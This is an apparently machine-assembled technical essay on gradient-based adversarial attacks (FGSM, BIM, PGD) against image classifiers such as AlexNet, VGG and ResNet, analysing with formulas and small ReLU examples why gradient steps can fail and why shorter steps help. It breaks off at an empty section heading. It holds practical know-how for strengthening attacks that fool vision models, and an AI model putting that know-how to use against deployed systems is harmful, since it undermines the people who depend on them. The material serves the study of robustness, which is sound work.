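# Why the gradient can mislead attacks on ordinary vision networks, and why smaller steps help

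## Vision networks as continuous functions, and attacks that follow their gradient

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a score for each category in a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". The category with the highest score is its answer. Most classifiers since 2012 have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations, called layers, with settings learned from labelled pictures. Someone with access to the network can often change its answer by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a procedure for producing one is called an adversarial attack.

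Most attacks calculate how the score of the correct category would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, then shift all the pixels in the directions that lower the score. These responses, together called the gradient, are calculated at the current image. The gradient can change as the attack moves away from that image, sometimes enough that the score rises instead of falling.

### Logits, gradients and the budget

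Let $x$ be an image, represented as a list of $n$ numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. For a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, $n$ is 150,528. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and $F(x)$ is the logit of the true class. A final operation, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The softmax doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the network's answer changes from the true class once another class's logit exceeds $F(x)$.

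The input gradient $\nabla F(x)$ is the list of $n$ slopes of $F$ at the image $x$, one per pixel value. Backpropagation, the routine that also serves to train networks, delivers the whole list in a single backward pass. If $\delta$ is a change to the image and $g_i$ is the slope for pixel value $i$, the first-order prediction is

$$F(x+\delta)-F(x)\;\approx\;\nabla F(x)\cdot\delta=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i .$$

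A step is misleading when this sum is negative and $F$ nevertheless rises.

An attack also needs a limit, or it could replace the picture. The usual limit is a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the most that any pixel value may change over the whole attack. Some papers give $\epsilon$ in the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file and others as a fraction of the full range, so a budget of 8 levels equals 8/255, or about 0.031.

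Each term $g_i\delta_i$ is lowest when pixel $i$ moves by the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its slope, so moving every pixel this way minimizes the first-order prediction. The predicted fall is then $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. In high dimensions this sum is large even when every slope is small. Suppose each of the 150,528 slopes has size 0.001, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 then gives a predicted fall of about 4.7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the logit by about 0.01. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the existence of adversarial examples to this accumulation of many small effects.

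### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, makes the whole move at once:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla F(x)\big).$$

The sign function replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0, so pixels with steep and shallow slopes move equally far. For a purely linear model the method is exact, because the slopes are the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with logistic regression, a linear score passed through a squashing function, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with a budget of 0.25. For a deep network, the method relies on the hypothesis that the network is close enough to linear over a distance of $\epsilon$ that the slopes at $x$ can be used for the whole step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating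 the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best possible perturbation.

An iterative attack depends less on that hypothesis. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes small sign steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient before each one:

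$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla F(x_t)\big)\Big\}.$$

The clipping operation moves any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the budget, and also keeps it within the valid brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to one brightness level and the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon+4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8. They chose the number of steps by rule of thumb, so that the attack could reach the edge of the budget without too much computation. One level is also the smallest step that keeps pixel values whole. An attack with smaller steps has to use fractional values and round them at the end to produce an ordinary image file.

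Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write the clipping more generally, as a projection back onto the set of allowed images. They start each run from a random point inside the budget and often repeat the attack from many such points. Their formula shows the gradient at $x$ without a step index, but $x$ is best read as the current image $x_t$, since an attack that reused the first gradient would repeat the same move until it hit the edge of the budget.

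The formulas above lower $F$. Much of the literature has a plus sign instead, because the attack there raises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. Goodfellow, Kurakin and Mądry and their co-authors all write it that way, and so does the more recent *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a true class $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability $p_y$. In terms of the logits $F_k$ of all the classes, with $F_y=F$, the loss and its gradient are

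$$J=-F_y+\log\sum_k e^{F_k},\qquad \nabla J=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,(\nabla F_k-\nabla F_y).$$

Raising $J$ therefore pushes the true-class logit down relative to its competitors, with the most weight on whichever competitor is currently the most probable. This usually agrees with lowering $F$, but a step may lower $F$ and leave the answer unchanged because every other logit fell too, or it may raise $F$ slightly while a competitor rises faster. Lowering $F$ is easier to reason about because it involves a single function. A minus sign in a paper's attack formula does not always mean that the attack lowers $F$, though. Carlini and Wagner also write FGSM with a minus sign, but their formula lowers the loss for a target class that the attacker wants the network to choose.

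### AlexNet, VGG and ResNet

The layers of $F$ determine its shape, and therefore whether following the gradient works. Three families of network are the standard examples.

AlexNet is the oldest of these networks. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 classes in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It has five convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected ones. A convolutional layer computes weighted sums over small patches of its input, using the same weights at every position, while a fully connected layer computes weighted sums over its whole input. Rectified linear units (ReLUs) between these layers replace negative numbers with zero and leave the others unchanged. Max-pooling follows three of the convolutions and keeps only the largest number in each small window. The original network also used local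 response normalization, which divides each value by a quantity computed from neighbouring channels. Later versions often omit this step, including the one in Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*.

VGG, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), has more layers and a plainer design. It uses 3 by 3 convolutions almost throughout, with a ReLU after every hidden layer, five max-pooling layers and three fully connected layers at the end. Its versions have 11 to 19 layers with trainable weights. Simonyan and Zisserman tried local response normalization in one version, but it didn't improve accuracy, so they left it out of the deeper ones.

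ResNet has up to 152 layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) made this depth trainable with skip connections. A block of layers computes some function $R(u)$ of its input $u$, and the block's output is $R(u)+u$, followed by a ReLU. ResNet has a single max-pooling layer, near the start, and takes a plain average over positions near the end. After each convolution comes batch normalization, which shifts and rescales the values. During training, the shift and scale depend on the other images in the batch. At test time they are constants, so the operation is a linear transform, as *Batch Normalization* (2015) points out. If the network is left in training mode by mistake during an attack, the logit of one image depends on the other images in its batch, and $F(x)$ is no longer a function of $x$ alone.

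### Why the output cannot jump

A function is continuous at $x$ if its output stays within any given tolerance of its value at $x$ whenever the input is close enough to $x$. The logits of all three networks are continuous at every image because each type of layer is continuous.

Convolutions, fully connected layers, averages and test-time batch normalization are continuous because they are affine, meaning they only multiply their inputs by constants, add the results and add further constants. A skip connection is continuous because it adds two continuous functions. The local response normalization in the original AlexNet is also continuous, because the denominator it divides by includes a positive constant that keeps it from reaching zero.

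ReLU and max-pooling are continuous, but their slopes can jump. For an input $u$, ReLU gives 0 when $u$ is negative and $u$ when it is positive. Both formulas give 0 at $u=0$, so the output has no gap there, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Max-pooling over two numbers $a$ and $b$ gives the larger one. It switches between them where $a=b$, so its output has no gap there either, but the input it responds to changes abruptly. A point where the value is continuous but the slope jumps is called a kink.

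A network made of continuous layers is itself continuous, however many layers it has. The logit stays within a given tolerance if the input to the last layer stays close enough to its original value. That input stays close enough if the input to the layer before it changes little enough, and so on back to the pixels.

*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness using established attacks* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extends the same layer-by-layer argument to give an exact description of the network. At a given image, every ReLU is either on or off, so it multiplies its input by 1 or 0, and every max-pooling window copies its largest input. As long as none of these choices changes, every layer is affine, so the whole network is too. The images that share the same choices form a linear region, a many-sided body with flat faces, and inside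 it the true-class logit is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The space of images splits into a finite number of these regions, though far too many to list.

In a network without local response normalization, the logit can change between two images by at most the distance between them times the steepest slope in any region. This is a stronger guarantee than continuity, though the steepest slope may be very large. In such a network, an attack step that stays inside one region also changes $F$ by exactly the predicted amount, so if the actual change differs, the step must have crossed at least one kink.

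### Continuous, differentiable, slowly changing

Discussions of attacks tend to call networks "smooth" without saying in which sense, and at least three properties could be meant.

Continuity prevents jumps in the output but doesn't constrain the slope, so a continuous function may start rising immediately past a point where its measured slope was downward.

If a function is differentiable at a point, it has a gradient there, and the error of the first-order prediction shrinks faster than the step does. ReLU is continuous everywhere but not differentiable at zero. A ReLU network fails to be differentiable only on the boundaries between its linear regions. These boundaries have no volume, so an attack will rarely land exactly on one, and software returns some slope even when it does. But we can't infer from differentiability how short a step must be for the prediction to be accurate.

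How far the gradient's prediction holds depends on how fast the gradient changes. If the gradients at any two nearby images differ by at most a small constant times the distance between the images, the prediction stays good over a correspondingly long step. A differentiable function can lack this property. For example, $f(u)=\sin(100u)/100$ has derivatives of every order and stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope falls from 1 at $u=0$ to −1 at $u=0.0314$, almost exactly the common budget of 8/255. A step of that length to the left from $u=0$ should lower $f$ by 0.031 according to the slope there, but it leaves $f$ almost unchanged.

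ReLU networks do not fit neatly into this scheme because their gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the kinks between regions. Whether the gradient changes slowly over the length of an attack depends on how many kinks the attack crosses, how large the jumps are, and whether they tend to add up or cancel. Knowing that the network is continuous does not help determine any of these.

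### What Tao and colleagues claim

Tao, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks*, take a position on how much all this matters in practice. The paper, which the journal *IEEE Transactions on Circuits and Systems for Video Technology* accepted in January 2024, is mainly about adaptive networks, which switch parts of themselves on or off depending on the image. Ordinary networks come in as the milder case, with AlexNet, VGG and ResNet as the named examples. About these, Tao and colleagues assert the following:

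- The gradient at the current image "cannot determine the status of the network output at the nearby point".
- A smaller step size easily weakens the problem, since the mapping is "usually smooth local".
- Where the mapping fluctuates strongly over a short distance, second-order derivatives can help.
- On ordinary networks the problem "does not cause a significant effect on attack performance".

They support this with a sketch of a curve over a one-dimensional input. The curve slopes one way at the starting point, but following that slope leads to a nearby point where the output is no lower than before. Their experiments measure how well attacks succeed against adaptive networks, with ordinary ResNets as a reference, and never compare the predicted change in a logit with the actual one. Their argument for continuity is also looser than it should be. They derive it from the fact that networks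 consist of the four operations of arithmetic, but division is discontinuous wherever the denominator passes through zero.

The statement about the gradient and the nearby point is true of any function known only by its slope at one place, so it leaves open how often real networks produce misleading steps and at what distance. Mądry and colleagues found that some of the perturbations that fooled their networks had a negative inner product with the loss gradient at the clean image, so a first-order approximation would have predicted a lower loss. They also found that the perturbations aligned less with that gradient as their allowed size grew.

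The advice to take smaller steps is sound in principle, because wherever the gradient exists and is not zero, a short enough step against it must lower $F$. But "usually smooth local" is an empirical claim about how fast the gradient changes, and Tao and colleagues report no measurement of that rate. If the steps had to be as short as a thousandth of a brightness level, the advice would be correct but useless.

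It is less clear how second derivatives could help. $F$ is exactly linear inside each linear region, so for a standard VGG or ResNet the logit's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) is zero at almost every image. Any benefit would have to come from the curvature that the softmax adds to the loss, or from comparing gradients at points some distance apart.

An iterative attack can have a high success rate even if the gradient is often wrong, because it computes a new gradient at each step and may well recover from several misleading steps and still change the answer within its budget. The one-dimensional sketch cannot settle how often the gradient is wrong either. On a line, one bend in the curve is enough to reverse the outcome, whereas a sign step on a real image changes up to 150,528 values at once and can cross many kinks, some of which raise the logit while others lower it.

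## How a step along the gradient can raise the output it was meant to lower

The curve that Tao and colleagues sketched has one input, so a reader can see where it turns upward. A function of 150,528 pixel values can't be plotted this way, but a short calculation gives the exact condition under which a step raises the output it was meant to lower. It also shows why, and in what sense, shorter steps are safer.

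### The true change is an average of slopes

Take a step $d$ from the image $x$ and move along it at constant speed, so that at time $t$, between 0 and 1, the image is $x+td$. The logit along the way is an ordinary function of one number, and its slope at time $t$ is $\nabla F(x+td)\cdot d$. Adding up a function's slope over an interval gives its total change:

$$F(x+d)-F(x)=\int_0^1\nabla F(x+td)\cdot d\;dt=\bar g\cdot d,\qquad \bar g=\int_0^1\nabla F(x+td)\,dt .$$

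Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient along the segment from $x$ to $x+d$. The lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) derive their results on step sizes from this identity.

The first-order prediction uses the gradient at the starting point, $g=\nabla F(x)$, in place of $\bar g$. A step is therefore misleading exactly when $g\cdot d$ is negative and $\bar g\cdot d$ is positive, which means that the error $(\bar g-g)\cdot d$ is larger than the predicted fall. A big change in the gradient does not guarantee this, because the slopes may change mainly for pixels that $d$ barely moves, or the changes may cancel in the sum. The slope along $d$ may also become more negative, and then $F$ falls further than predicted.

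Kinks do not invalidate the formula. A straight segment crosses finitely many of them, and isolated points contribute nothing to an integral. (If the segment happens to run along the boundary between two linear regions, the full gradient does not exist there, but the slope in the direction of travel does, and that is all the integral needs.) For a network that is linear within each region, the integral even reduces to a sum. Suppose the slope along the step jumps by $J_1, J_2,\dots$ at times $t_1,t_2,\dots$ Each jump affects only the part of the step that remains after it, so

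$$F(x+d)-F(x)=g\cdot d+\sum_j J_j\,(1-t_j).$$

The step raises the output when the kinks it crosses add more to the output than the gradient predicted it would lose. A kink near the end of the step has little effect, and one where the slope jumps downward helps the attack. A shorter step can cross fewer kinks, and those it still crosses come proportionally later in the step, so they have less effect relative to the predicted fall. A single step can cross a great many kinks. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that, on a small classifier of 32 by 32 colour pictures, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLUs and 20.60% of the max-pooling units.

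### A safe step length when the gradient changes gradually

A guarantee needs some limit on how fast the gradient can change. The usual one is that for any two images $x$ and $y$,

$$|\nabla F(x)-\nabla F(y)|\le L\,|x-y| ,$$

where the bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. This property has the name $L$-smoothness in textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026).

At time $t$ the image has moved a distance $t|d|$, so the gradient has changed by at most $Lt|d|$, and the slope along the step by at most $Lt|d|^2$. The average of $t$ between 0 and 1 is one half, which gives

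$$F(x+d)\le F(x)+g\cdot d+\frac{L}{2}|d|^2 .$$

For a plain gradient step, $d=-\eta g$ with some positive number $\eta$, this becomes

$$F(x-\eta g)\le F(x)-\eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)|g|^2 .$$

The bracket is positive for every $\eta$ below $2/L$, so any such step lowers $F$, provided the gradient is not zero. The guaranteed fall is largest at $\eta=1/L$, where it equals $|g|^2/(2L)$, and shrinks to zero as $\eta$ approaches $2/L$. *Mathematics of Data Science* states the result only for $\eta$ up to $1/L$, where the fall is at least half of what the gradient predicts.

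No step-size limit above $2/L$ works for every function. If $F(x)=Lx^2/2$, a step with $\eta=2/L$ goes from $x$ to $-x$ and leaves $F$ unchanged, and any longer step raises it. For many functions, though, longer steps still lower the output. The earlier example $\sin(100u)/100$ has $L=100$ and a slope of 1 at $u=0$, so the inequality guarantees a fall only for steps shorter than 0.02, but the function stays below its starting value for any step up to 0.0314. Longer steps can work because $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes anywhere and in any direction, whereas the attack follows one short path.

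It also covers changes in both directions, but only upward bending can make the function fall less than its gradient predicts. A function that bends only downward falls at least as far as predicted, whatever the length of the step. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, defines smoothness by the upper bound on $F(x+d)$ alone, which leaves downward bending unrestricted.

Small steps are safe because the predicted fall is proportional to the step's length, while the error bound is proportional to its square. Making a step ten times shorter divides the predicted fall by 10 and the error bound by 100.

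### The version for sign steps

FGSM, BIM and PGD move every pixel by the same amount $\alpha$, so a Euclidean measure of distance suits them badly. Moving 150,528 values by 8/255 each adds up to a Euclidean distance of about 12, although no pixel changes visibly. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, instead compare the total change in all the slopes with the largest change in any single coordinate:

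$$\sum_i\big|\nabla_iF(x)-\nabla_iF(y)\big|\le L_\infty\,\max_i|x_i-y_i| .$$

They study the training of networks, where the coordinates are weights and not pixels, but the argument is the same for any function. With $\|g\|_1$ for the sum of the absolute slopes, a sign step satisfies

$$F\big(x-\alpha\operatorname{sign}(g)\big)\le F(x)-\alpha\|g\|_1+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}L_\infty .$$

The output must fall whenever $\alpha$ is below $2\|g\|_1/L_\infty$. In the earlier example with 150,528 slopes of size 0.001, $\|g\|_1$ is about 150. A step of 8/255 could then raise the output only if $L_\infty$ exceeded roughly 9,600, and an $L_\infty$ that large would allow every slope to reverse by the end of the step. For a step of 1/255, $L_\infty$ would have to exceed roughly 77,000.

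This limit depends on the gradient, unlike the limit of $2/L$. A plain gradient step gets shorter as the gradient shrinks, but a sign step keeps its length. An $\alpha$ that is safe at the clean image can therefore be too large later in the attack, when the image is near a low point of $F$.

Splitting a move into several steps reduces the error even though the total distance stays the same. If an attack takes $N$ steps of length $\alpha/N$ and computes a new gradient $g_t$ before each, adding up the inequalities gives

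$$F(x_N)\le F(x_0)-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\|g_t\|_1+\frac{\alpha^2L_\infty}{2N}.$$

Splitting one step into ten equal smaller steps reduces the total error bound to a tenth. The predicted gain then uses the gradients at ten images along the way, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at the first image.

Sign steps and clipping make the balance less favourable in real attacks. A sign step moves pixels with tiny slopes as far as the rest. These pixels add almost nothing to the predicted fall, but moving them can change the other slopes or push a ReLU over its threshold. Clipping can shorten a pixel's move but never reverse it, so the step is still predicted to lower the output as long as some pixel with a non-zero slope can move. Late in an attack, however, most pixels may already be at the edge of the budget, so only the remaining ones contribute to the predicted fall.

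The inequality is more useful for explaining why small steps work than for choosing a step size. $L_\infty$ can be anything from $L$, if all the curvature lies along one pixel, to $n$ times $L$, if the output curves equally along every pixel. Balles and colleagues point out that computing the corresponding quantity is NP-hard even for a single known Hessian, so no known method is fast for large cases.

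The gradients of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet jump at every kink, so two images on either side of a kink can be arbitrarily close and still have gradients that differ by a fixed amount. These networks therefore have no finite $L$ or $L_\infty$, and no single step length is safe everywhere. Small steps are still safe in the weaker sense that the safe length depends on the distance to the next kink.

### A worked example with two ReLUs

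The smallest network that shows the problem has a single pixel value $x$ and two ReLUs:

$$F(x)=2-\operatorname{ReLU}(x)+3\operatorname{ReLU}(x-1).$$

For $x$ below 0, both ReLUs are off and $F$ is constant at 2. Between 0 and 1, only $\operatorname{ReLU}(x)$ is on, so $F=2-x$ falls with a slope of −1. Above 1, both are on and $F=2x-1$ rises with a slope of 2. $F$ reaches its minimum of 1 at the kink $x=1$.

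An attack that starts at $x=0.5$, where $F=1.5$, finds a slope of −1 and moves to the right. The length of its step decides the outcome:

| Step | New $x$ | Predicted $F$ | Actual $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The prediction is exact up to the kink. Over a step of 1, the slope is −1 for the first half and 2 for the second, so $F$ falls by 0.5 and then rises by 1, a net increase of 0.5. A step of 0.75 leaves $F$ unchanged, and any shorter step lowers it.

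The same calculation works for any single kink. If the slope along the path is $-a$ up to a kink at distance $r$ and $b$ beyond it, with $a$ and $b$ positive, then every step shorter than $r(1+a/b)$ lowers $F$. In the example, this limit is $0.5\times1.5=0.75$. The limit shrinks to zero as the image approaches the kink, whereas in the smooth case the same $\eta$ works everywhere.

Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, describe a more cautious guarantee, in which improvement is certain only up to the nearest boundary between regions, because the gradient carries no information about what lies beyond it. They also warn that even a very small step into a neighbouring region can deviate significantly from the intended direction. This is too strong if it refers to the output. They describe ReLU as discontinuous, but it is continuous,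 so a very short step across a kink can raise $F$ only very slightly. The gradient may be quite different after the step, but the attack computes that new gradient before stepping again.

Repeated short steps can also overshoot the minimum. With sign steps of 0.25, the attack goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 1, where $F$ has its minimum. Software usually takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, so at $x=1$ it treats the second ReLU as off and returns a total slope of −1. The attack therefore moves on to 1.25, where $F=1.5$ and the slope is 2, then returns to 1 and keeps alternating between these two points for as long as it runs. It is at the minimum after ten steps, but an eleventh takes it back to 1.25, where the output is as high as it was at the start.

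The steps alternate even when they never land exactly on the kink. From a start of 0.4, the same steps lead to 0.65, 0.9 and 1.15, then alternate between 0.9 and 1.15 without ever reaching 1. Plain gradient steps with $\eta=0.25$ do no better. From 0.5 they reach 1.25 in the same way, but the steeper slope there sends them back to 0.75, and they cycle through 0.75, 1 and 1.25.

An attack should therefore return the best image it has visited rather than simply the last. It should also shorten its step once the output stops falling, as some attacks do automatically. With sign steps of 0.01, this attack would stay within 0.01 of the minimum once it reached it, and $F$ would stay within 0.02 of its lowest value.

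### Max-pooling and the inputs that lose

Max-pooling causes the same kind of error in another way. Consider a pooling window with two inputs that both depend on one pixel value:

$$F(x)=\max(1-x,\;2x-0.5).$$

At $x=0.25$ the inputs are 0.75 and 0, so $F$ equals the larger one, 0.75. Backpropagation multiplies the first input's slope by 1 and the second's by 0, which gives a gradient of −1. But the second input rises with a slope of 2 and overtakes the first at $x=0.5$. A step of 0.2 to the right changes the inputs to 0.55 and 0.4, and $F$ falls to 0.55 as predicted. A step of 0.5 changes them to 0.25 and 1. The first input still falls as the gradient predicted, but the second now determines $F$, which rises to 1. Any step to the right shorter than 0.375 would have lowered $F$.

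Replacing the second input with $2x-5$ changes neither the value nor the gradient at $x=0.25$. The second input now stays smaller than the first throughout the step of 0.5, so the step lowers $F$ to 0.25. An attack that uses only the value and the gradient at the starting image cannot distinguish between the two functions, even though its step lowers only one of them.

The direction of the error depends on the later layers. Max-pooling and ReLU are both convex functions of their inputs, and Chewi notes that a convex function lies above each of its tangent lines. So for given changes in its inputs, the output of a pooling window or a ReLU is never lower than its own gradient predicts. If the later layers multiply that output by a positive weight, the error raises the logit and works against the attack. If the weight is negative, the error lowers the logit further. In the two-ReLU example,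 the positively weighted term $3\operatorname{ReLU}(x-1)$ makes the output rise, while any error from $-\operatorname{ReLU}(x)$ can only lower it. A real network contains many of both kinds, so some of the errors cancel.

Max pooling also hides some kinks. If a ReLU switches on but its output is still not the largest in the next pooling window, the switch does not affect the logit. A count of switched ReLUs therefore overstates the number of kinks that an attack step meets. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026), which is about stealing a network's weights, has to account for this effect because its method looks for the points where ReLUs switch.

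### What software returns exactly at a kink or a tie

At $x=1$ in the ReLU example, the slope is −1 on the left and 2 on the right, so there is no gradient. Mathematicians instead use the Clarke subdifferential, which *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes as the set of all weighted averages of the gradients in the adjoining regions. Here it is the interval from −1 to 2. Because the interval contains 0, $x=1$ is a stationary point in this generalized sense, equivalent to a point where the gradient is zero.

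Where an operation has no true gradient, software still returns a single number. The *Autograd mechanics* page in the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, lists the rules it applies in order. PyTorch uses the true gradient if one exists at the point. If the operation is convex around the point, it uses the smallest member of the set of subgradients, and it treats concave operations in the same way. In the remaining cases, it extends the gradient by continuity or picks a value arbitrarily. For ReLU at zero, the set runs from 0 to 1, so PyTorch uses 0. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that TensorFlow and JAX, two other libraries, also use 0.

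These rules apply to one operation at a time, so combining them may not give the smallest member of the set for the whole function. At $x=1$ that member is 0, which would have kept the attack at the minimum, but the combined rules give −1. The result can even fall outside the set. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, give the example $\operatorname{ReLU}(x)-\operatorname{ReLU}(-x)$. This function equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the software returns 0 at $x=0$.

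When inputs to max-pooling tie, the standard libraries send the whole gradient to the first of them, according to *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024). PyTorch's `maximum`, a separate function that returns the larger of two numbers, splits the gradient evenly. A developer explains in the forum thread *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions* that the even split is the smallest valid gradient of that function. In the pooling example, the tie is at $x=0.5$, the lowest point of $F$. The first-index rule returns −1 there, or 2 if the two inputs are in the opposite order, and the even split returns 0.5. All three values are in the valid set, but each sends a sign step away from the minimum.

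An attack can also get stuck at $x=0$ in the ReLU example. $F$ is flat to the left of this point and falls to the right, but software treats the first ReLU as off and returns a slope of 0. A sign step then leaves $x$ unchanged, even though moving right would immediately lower $F$. More generally, Yu and Gao write that the usual gradient at a boundary does not account for the directions that would switch the neuron on. They add that this happens often in large networks because an image is always near the boundaries of many neurons. But the failure requires the input to a ReLU to be exactly zero, and an image that is merely near a boundary still has a correct gradient.

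*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for nearly all functions used in deep learning, automatic differentiation returns the true gradient at almost every input. The boundaries' lack of volume isn't enough to prove this, because inputs can still all land on a kink. This happens if an earlier layer outputs the constant 1/2 and a later one has its kink at 1/2. Automatic differentiation still returns the correct gradient here, which is 0, because the earlier layer's slope is 0 and the product is therefore 0 whatever the later layer contributes.

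The same reasoning applies to a very common tie. In AlexNet and VGG, max-pooling comes after ReLU, so a window contains only zeros when all its ReLUs are off. Such ties persist over whole regions of image space, but they are harmless as long as the inputs to those ReLUs are strictly negative, because the gradient is then 0 whichever zero the software selects.

Computers, however, round their numbers, which makes exact coincidences more likely than in theory. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random settings of the weights for a small fully connected network and compared the gradients they got by setting the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and to 1. The gradients differed for every setting with 16-bit numbers, for 40% with 32-bit numbers, and for none with 64-bit numbers. The risk to a single attack step is lower than these percentages, because a setting counted as affected if the gradients differed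 anywhere in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, and the affected batches were rare. The experiment also used gradients with respect to weights, whereas an attack needs gradients with respect to pixels.

Ties between positive inputs are more likely to affect an attack. Boustany notes that they occur where neighbouring pixels are identical, as in the plain background of a digit. A convolution gives the same response at every position inside a uniform patch, so all the inputs to a pooling window can tie, and the first-index rule then passes the gradient to only one of them. An attack that starts from the clean image uses this uneven gradient for its first step. PGD's random start avoids most of the problem because it gives the pixels slightly different values before the attack computes any gradient.

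For an ordinary attack at 32-bit precision, the convention for the gradient at a kink matters little. It can spoil an occasional step, but the next gradient usually corrects the error. Crossing kinks causes errors far more often than landing on one. The convention matters mainly in 16-bit arithmetic, or when an attack computes a gradient of exactly zero.

### Local progress is all that small steps guarantee

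The descent inequality guarantees that each short step lowers a smooth function, but not that the attack will find the worst image within the budget. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* shows that if the function has a lower bound, plain gradient steps with a fixed $\eta$ below $2/L$ eventually make the gradient as small as one likes. That happens at the bottom of any valley, however shallow, and can also happen at a saddle point, where the function is level but still falls in some direction.

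A third ReLU turns the earlier example into a case where small steps do worse than a large one:

$$F(x)=2-\operatorname{ReLU}(x)+3\operatorname{ReLU}(x-1)-4\operatorname{ReLU}(x-1.5).$$

$F$ is the same as before up to $x=1.5$, then falls again with a slope of −2. With a budget of 2 around the starting point 0.5, the best reachable point is $x=2.5$, where $F=0$. Short steps settle around $x=1$, where $F=1$, but a single step of 2 passes over the peak at $x=1.5$ and lands on the best point. The gradient at 0.5 gave no reason to expect this, since extrapolating from it gives a value of −0.5, which no point within the budget attains.

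No choice of steps removes this limitation in general. Chewi presents a classic theorem about functions on an $n$-dimensional cube whose value changes by at most $K$ times the largest change in any coordinate. In the worst case, any deterministic method that works by evaluating the function needs at least $\lfloor K/(2\tau)\rfloor^n$ evaluations to come within $\tau$ of the minimum, and variants of the theorem cover methods that also use gradients or random choices. For 150,528 pixel values and a ratio $K/(2\tau)$ of only 2, that number has more than 45,000 digits. A trained network may be far easier to search than the hardest function in this very broad class, but the reason would have to be something other than continuity and limited slopes, which every function in the class has.

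Kinks weaken the guarantee further, because with them an attack can stall at a place that is not even the bottom of a valley. Take two pixel values $u$ and $v$ and

$$F(u,v)=10\,|u-v|-(u+v),$$

which two ReLUs can express, since $|u-v|=\operatorname{ReLU}(u-v)+\operatorname{ReLU}(v-u)$. The function has a narrow ravine along the line $u=v$, and its floor slopes downward as both values increase. When $u$ is larger than $v$, the slopes are 9 for $u$ and −11 for $v$, so a sign step lowers $u$ and raises $v$ by the same amount. On the other side of the ravine it does the opposite. In both cases $u+v$ remains constant. From $(0.3,\,0)$, steps of 0.1 lead to $(0.2,\,0.1)$ and then back and forth between that point and $(0.1,\,0.2)$, with $F$ stuck at 0.7. Each of these steps has a predicted fall of 2 and an actual fall of 0.

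Shrinking the step brings the attack closer to the floor of the ravine, where $F=-0.3$, but doesn't move it along the ravine. The lowest value within a budget of 1 is −2, at $(1,\,1)$. The attack moves toward that point only if a step lands exactly on $u=v$. There the software treats both ReLUs as off and returns a slope of −1 for each pixel, so the next step goes straight down the ravine.

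## How quickly the gradient changes in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet

A short step is sure to lower the output only until it reaches the next kink. Past the kink, the effect depends on how much the slope changes there. How quickly the gradient of a ReLU network changes therefore depends on how densely the kinks lie around an image and how much the slope changes at each one. Theoretical predictions of the density match experiments fairly well. The changes in slope matter more to an attack, but much less is known about them.

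### The distance to the nearest boundary

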